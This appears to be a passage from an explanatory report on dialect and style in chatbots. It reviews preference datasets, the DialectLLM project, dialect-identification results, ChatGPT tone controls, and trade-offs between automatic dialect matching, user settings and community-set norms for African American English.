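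No model was most people's favorite. Among the Americans, the most popular model had a 45% chance of getting the top rating when shown with three others. This doesn't prove that tastes differ, because people with identical tastes would also split their choices among equally good models. Differences between regions are stronger evidence. One small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. But rankings varied a lot between random samples of 100 people, so some of these shifts may be due to chance.

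Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compared how much people vary with how much models vary. The polling company YouGov recruited representative samples totaling 15,000 people from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations, and chose among four answers to each. Two answers reflected opposite values, one was balanced, and one was Llama 3.3 70B's default. The analysis used two scales from research on values around the world. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

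The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests in their own words and used GPT-4o to judge which values the answers reflected. In all five countries, people's scores were spread across both scales and centered near the balanced answer. The models' answers in English were almost entirely at the secular and self-expression ends, where only 41% of people's scores fell.

Some of the spread in people's scores is probably noise, because each person's score on a scale is based on about seven choices, while each model answered every request. But noise would scatter people's scores around the same center, so it can't explain why the models' scores fall to one side of it.

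This uniformity also limits what a model can learn from people's choices. Developers usually collect candidate answers by running a model several times, but four such answers included at least one with traditional values only 15% of the time, so a rater who wanted one usually couldn't choose it. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked the model for four responses that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. Models fine-tuned on choices between ordinary answers hardly moved toward the values they were meant to learn, while those trained on the more varied answers beat the original model in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, so the results show that varied answers make a preference learnable, but they don't show that people liked the resulting models.

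The team used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median participant held 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, which makes it easier to learn one person's preferences.

Neither dataset contains much information about style. PRISM's participants rated whether their favorite answer was "well-written" and could comment freely on each conversation. One of them, quoted by Zhang and colleagues, missed being asked questions because "a conversation is a back and forth", which is a complaint about a conversational norm. But Kirk and colleagues told the models to stay within about 50 words, so PRISM provides little evidence of how much people want a chatbot to say. It records participants' ethnicity and country but not their dialect.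 Community Alignment varies values rather than style, although participants explained 44% of their choices, and some explanations may mention tone.

A developer could collect the missing data by asking a model for four answers that differ in manner instead of values. This would probably work for length and warmth. It is riskier for dialect, because the model might offer raters a choice between Standard English and a caricature. If raters then chose Standard English, the developer would learn little about what they would think of a good reply in AAE.

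### Building conversations in nine dialects

DialectLLM, the project in which linguists marked which features of their own English an AI model should use, is an attempt to produce better material. It covers American, Australian, British, Canadian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish English. Oh and colleagues built the conversations in five steps:

1. They had language models search the web for differences in vocabulary and spelling, such as the Irish "hot press" for a linen closet. For grammar, they started from an atlas of 235 features found across varieties of English.
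2. Linguists and other native speakers rated how common each feature is in their country, from 1 (never used) to 4 (required). For each grammatical feature, they also marked whether a model should use it.
3. Language models wrote conversations between a user and an assistant in Standard American English, built around words that differ between dialects.
4. A model converted these conversations into the other dialects. It applied the grammar rules one at a time, because models given all the rules at once tended to slip back into American grammar. It always applied a feature rated 4, and applied one rated 3 with a probability of 60% and one rated 2 with a probability of 30%.
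5. Further checks removed mistakes such as "aubergine" in Australian English, where people say "eggplant".

The team made three versions of each conversation. One changes only vocabulary and spelling, another adds the grammar people use, and the third adds only the grammar the annotators wanted from a model.

The annotators rejected many of the atlas's features for a model's replies (up to 90%, depending on the dialect), so Oh and colleagues conclude that a model should understand far more of a dialect than it produces. They argue that earlier projects reinforced stereotypes by giving models every feature linguists had recorded. One such project produced the supposedly Irish question "Thou have any tips for keeping sheets neat", which Irish annotators called archaic.

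That example also shows why the 90% is hard to interpret. Annotators could reject a feature because nobody in their country talks that way anymore, or because people do but a machine shouldn't. Only the second reason supports a separate standard for machines. The instructions also encouraged annotators to reject features. The published version, for Nigerian English, says it is important that models "respond in a grammatically correct manner". An annotator who read this would probably reject "me and Sarah are going", however natural it sounds. The figure therefore overstates how many features dialect speakers would reject without being prompted, though the comments about excessive slang suggest they would still reject many.

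The restrained version can also sound unnatural. In a published Australian sample, the assistant responds to plans for a road trip with "That there sounds like an exciting adventure!" Each rule may be right by itself, but a program that applies rules one after another doesn't account for when a speaker would use them.

The team also tested whether 17 models could read a conversation and pick its dialect from a list of nine. Even the best were right only about 70% of the time, and Qwen3-8B was right about a third of the time. Always answering "British" would have been right for 26% of the longest conversations and 37% of the shortest, because many of the shortest fit several dialects.

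The errors mostly favored the varieties with the most text online. Models tended to mistake Canadian and Philippine English for American, and Irish, Scottish and Indian English for British. Every model correctly identified less than 40% of the Canadian conversations. Claude Opus 4.1 got 33% of them right and labeled 31% American. Mistaking a Canadian for an American usually does little harm, but other errors are more awkward. In an example from Oh and colleagues, a customer asks a shopping assistant for red pants in a medium, which means underwear if she is British.

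The best models of late 2026 are newer than these and may do better. However, the test was easier than real life in one respect, because the researchers deliberately filled the conversations with dialect features. After Qwen3-8B was trained on DialectLLM conversations, its accuracy on texts by real people from six countries rose from 38.9% to 58.3%. But the project treats each country as having one dialect and doesn't include AAE, so it can't show how well a model would recognize the zipper message.

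### Five designs

A company that accepts the case for more than one way of talking has several options, which the table compares with a single plain default. "Comprehension" means how easily the user understands the reply. It doesn't cover how well the chatbot understands the user, though every design fails if the chatbot reads "be sticking" as a single incident.

| Design | Comprehension | Dignity | Privacy | Cost of an error | Who decides |
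|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain default | Good for people used to the standard | Rarely mocks anyone, but may exclude | No guess about the user | Usually small, but the same people bear it every time | The developer |
| Tone controls | Good if the right setting exists | Users describe the reply, not themselves | Reveals a taste | Small, because the user can switch back | The user, from the developer's menu |
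| Automatic matching | Better for familiar words, worse for copied ambiguity | Can welcome or caricature | Requires guesses about the user | High if the user feels mocked | The model, as its developer trained it |
| Norms set by a speech community | Good if the dialect is accurate | Less risk of caricature, but may impose one style on a group | Depends on how the chatbot selects the dialect | Moderate, and hard for one user to correct | The community's representatives |
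| A less human voice | Good if it is plain | No false kinship, but may seem cold | No guess about the user | Usually small | The developer |

Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reports that OpenAI introduced tone controls on December 19, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, users can choose more, less or the default amount of warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists. In OpenAI's example of a request for job interview tips, the warmer reply begins "You've got this", and the less warm one recommends "company research" and "practiced responses". OpenAI intends the less warm replies to be just as long and complete, so users who dislike warmth shouldn't have to give up any of the advice.

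Users can also replace the default with one of six styles, including Friendly, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI calls the default "clear and neutral", but its example of a default answer to whether ants farm fungi begins "Yep—some ants are basically tiny mushroom farmers", which many people would consider casual. The chosen style may not carry over to an email or résumé that ChatGPT drafts, where the tone is supposed to fit the context. Van Koevering and Field similarly propose that models should write for a document's audience.

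None of these settings covers dialect. The customer with the zipper can choose fewer emojis from a menu, but she would have to request AAE in her own words. A labeled option might work well technically, since Kou and colleagues got far better results by naming AAE in the instructions than by asking the model to match the user's style. But menus only help people who open them, so the default would still need to be justified.

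A model that sounds less human avoids pretending to belong to a group. PRISM offers a little evidence on how people would receive such a model. Kirk and colleagues found that phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered an answer's rating, though less than an outright refusal did. But these phrases also decline to give an opinion, so people may have minded the missing answer more than the mechanical tone. All the style and formatting features in that analysis together explained only 6% of the variation in ratings. People were about evenly divided on DumT, Cheng and colleagues' method for making a model sound less human.

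Such a voice can also be wrong for the occasion. In another of OpenAI's examples, someone worries because a friend read their message an hour ago and hasn't replied. The response in the Efficient style is "You are assuming intent from silence." This is accurate, but an anxious person may hear it as a reprimand.

### The case for automatic matching

Ostrand and Berger (2024) argue in *Humans Linguistically Align to Their Conversational Partners, and Language Models Should Too* that chatbots should adapt to how each user talks without being told to. People learn how a particular partner talks and use this to predict what comes next. A model that doesn't adapt to its user makes no use of this ability. Ostrand and Berger expect adaptation to improve both the conversation and users' impressions of the model, including of its accuracy.

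Ostrand and Berger's premise that models don't adapt to individual users needs qualifying. Blevins and colleagues found that models often match the style of a conversation more than people do, at least in word choice. The premise is more plausible for dialect, and for adaptation that lasts from one conversation to the next. Ostrand and Berger's second benefit also carries a risk. If users think a model is more accurate because it talks like them, but it makes as many mistakes as before, they will catch fewer of its errors.

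Matching a user's way of talking doesn't always make replies easier to understand, because people don't necessarily find their own way of talking easy to follow. Knoeferle, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?*, review research on how people of different ages and language backgrounds use and process language. In one study, older adults telling a story from pictures used more pronouns than younger ones and often left it unclear whom they meant. A chatbot that copied this habit would be harder for anyone to follow. Someone writing in a second language probably doesn't want her grammatical mistakes copied either. Systems can also help people without copying how they speak. In a study of a voice-controlled home, older people benefited from early tips on how to use the system.

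When a chatbot doesn't adapt to how its users talk, they may change how they talk to it. Knoeferle and colleagues worry that people could gradually converge on a chatbot's style and lose some of their linguistic diversity, though they also wonder whether this matters when people are only talking to a machine. How much users change may depend on how well they think the chatbot understands them. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) reports that people generally align more with a partner they consider less able to understand them. A chatbot that reliably understands AAE would therefore give AAE speakers one less reason to change how they write, even if it always replies in Standard English.

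As a compromise, Knoeferle and colleagues suggest letting users choose how closely a model matches the way they talk. A language learner could choose a model that keeps to the standard language, as a strict teacher would, and someone who wants company could choose one that talks as they do.

### What matching has to infer

A chatbot can match a user's speech in two ways. It can copy features that she has already used, such as "y'all", without inferring who she is. Or it can classify her as an AAE speaker and add other features that it associates with AAE. The second way requires guessing her ethnicity, and with other varieties it may require guessing her social class.

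Such guesses will often be wrong, even with a good detector, because messages in dialect are rare. Suppose that 1,200 out of a million messages are in AAE, in line with the estimate by Kou and colleagues, and that a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. The share of flagged messages that are actually in AAE is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 1{,}200}{0.9 \times 1{,}200 + 0.01 \times 998{,}800} \approx 9.8\%$$

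About nine in ten people who got a reply in African American English (AAE) would not have written in AAE, and some would wonder why the chatbot had treated them as Black. Waiting for several messages before choosing a dialect would reduce these errors, but the chatbot would have to keep a growing profile of how each person writes.

Correctly guessing that a user speaks AAE can do harm too. Sandoval and colleagues point out that many Black Americans have good reason to be careful about where they use AAE, because employers and schools have identified people's race from their speech or writing and discriminated against them. If a shop's chatbot stores the label "AAE speaker" to improve its replies, the shop could also feed the label into the model that flags suspicious refund requests. Deleting the label wouldn't fully solve this, because anyone who reads a stored conversation in which the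 chatbot used AAE can infer that the user speaks it.

It would also be a mistake to infer from a user's race which dialect she wants. The Black Americans who rated texts for Sandoval and colleagues thought that radio interviews in Standard English could sound like something a Black American would say. Many people switch between the two varieties depending on the situation.

Copying only what the user has written is safer, and Kou and colleagues tested calibrated accommodation pairs, which reward a model for using about as much dialect as the user does. But a dialect setting that the user controls requires no guessing. The setting does reveal something about her, so a careful developer would let her use it for a single conversation without saving it.

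### Letting speakers set the norms

Speakers of AAE have the best claim to decide what an AAE setting would sound like, because they know the dialect and because outsiders have so often used it to mock them. They could also decide that a company shouldn't offer such a setting.

The survey by Sandoval and colleagues supports this idea only in part. For each situation, respondents could say that the model should always use Standard English, always use AAE, detect the user's variety, let the user switch, or do whatever worked. Switching was popular, which suggests that many wanted to decide for themselves. A rule made by a committee of AAE speakers would take that decision away from the developer, but it could take it away from the user too. It makes more sense for the community to decide what the AAE option contains and for each user to decide whether to turn it on.

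Even experts on the same dialect disagree about its features. In the five countries where Oh and colleagues used three annotators, all three agreed in 82% of cases on whether a feature existed. The researchers chose Nigerian annotators from Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa backgrounds to reflect the country's diversity, but used only one linguist for Australia. A panel for AAE would need people of different ages, regions and classes, and a way to settle their disagreements.

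Ratings alone could mislead such a panel. Participants in the study by Sandoval and colleagues tended to disagree that the real endings of tweets from an AAE collection contained features of AAE, rating them −0.57 on average on a scale from −2 to 2. GPT-4o mini's endings averaged 0.99. Many real tweets may have had no distinctive grammar in the part that participants judged. But a developer who trained a model to maximize this rating would push it to use more dialect than people do. The panel would have to judge whether the amount of dialect was right, as well as whether the text was recognizable as AAE.

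The developer would also have to pay the panel and give it real power. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that people whose feedback improves a model don't usually share in the profits. If a company used AAE speakers' advice to build a product and kept the proceeds, it could be accused of appropriation even if the result was authentic.

The average rating is a poor way to judge any of these designs because it can rise while some groups do worse. Kirk and colleagues simulated what would happen if different groups of 100 Americans chose one model for everybody. When the group was entirely white, the population as a whole appeared to do slightly better than when the group was representative, but people who weren't white did worse. Sorensen and colleagues propose measuring several goals separately and calling a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one better and none worse. A developer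 could apply this test to groups of users. An AAE setting would pass if it pleased the people who turned it on and left everyone else's replies unchanged. Automatic matching would fail if it pleased the same people but answered thousands of others in a dialect they hadn't used, even if the average rating rose.
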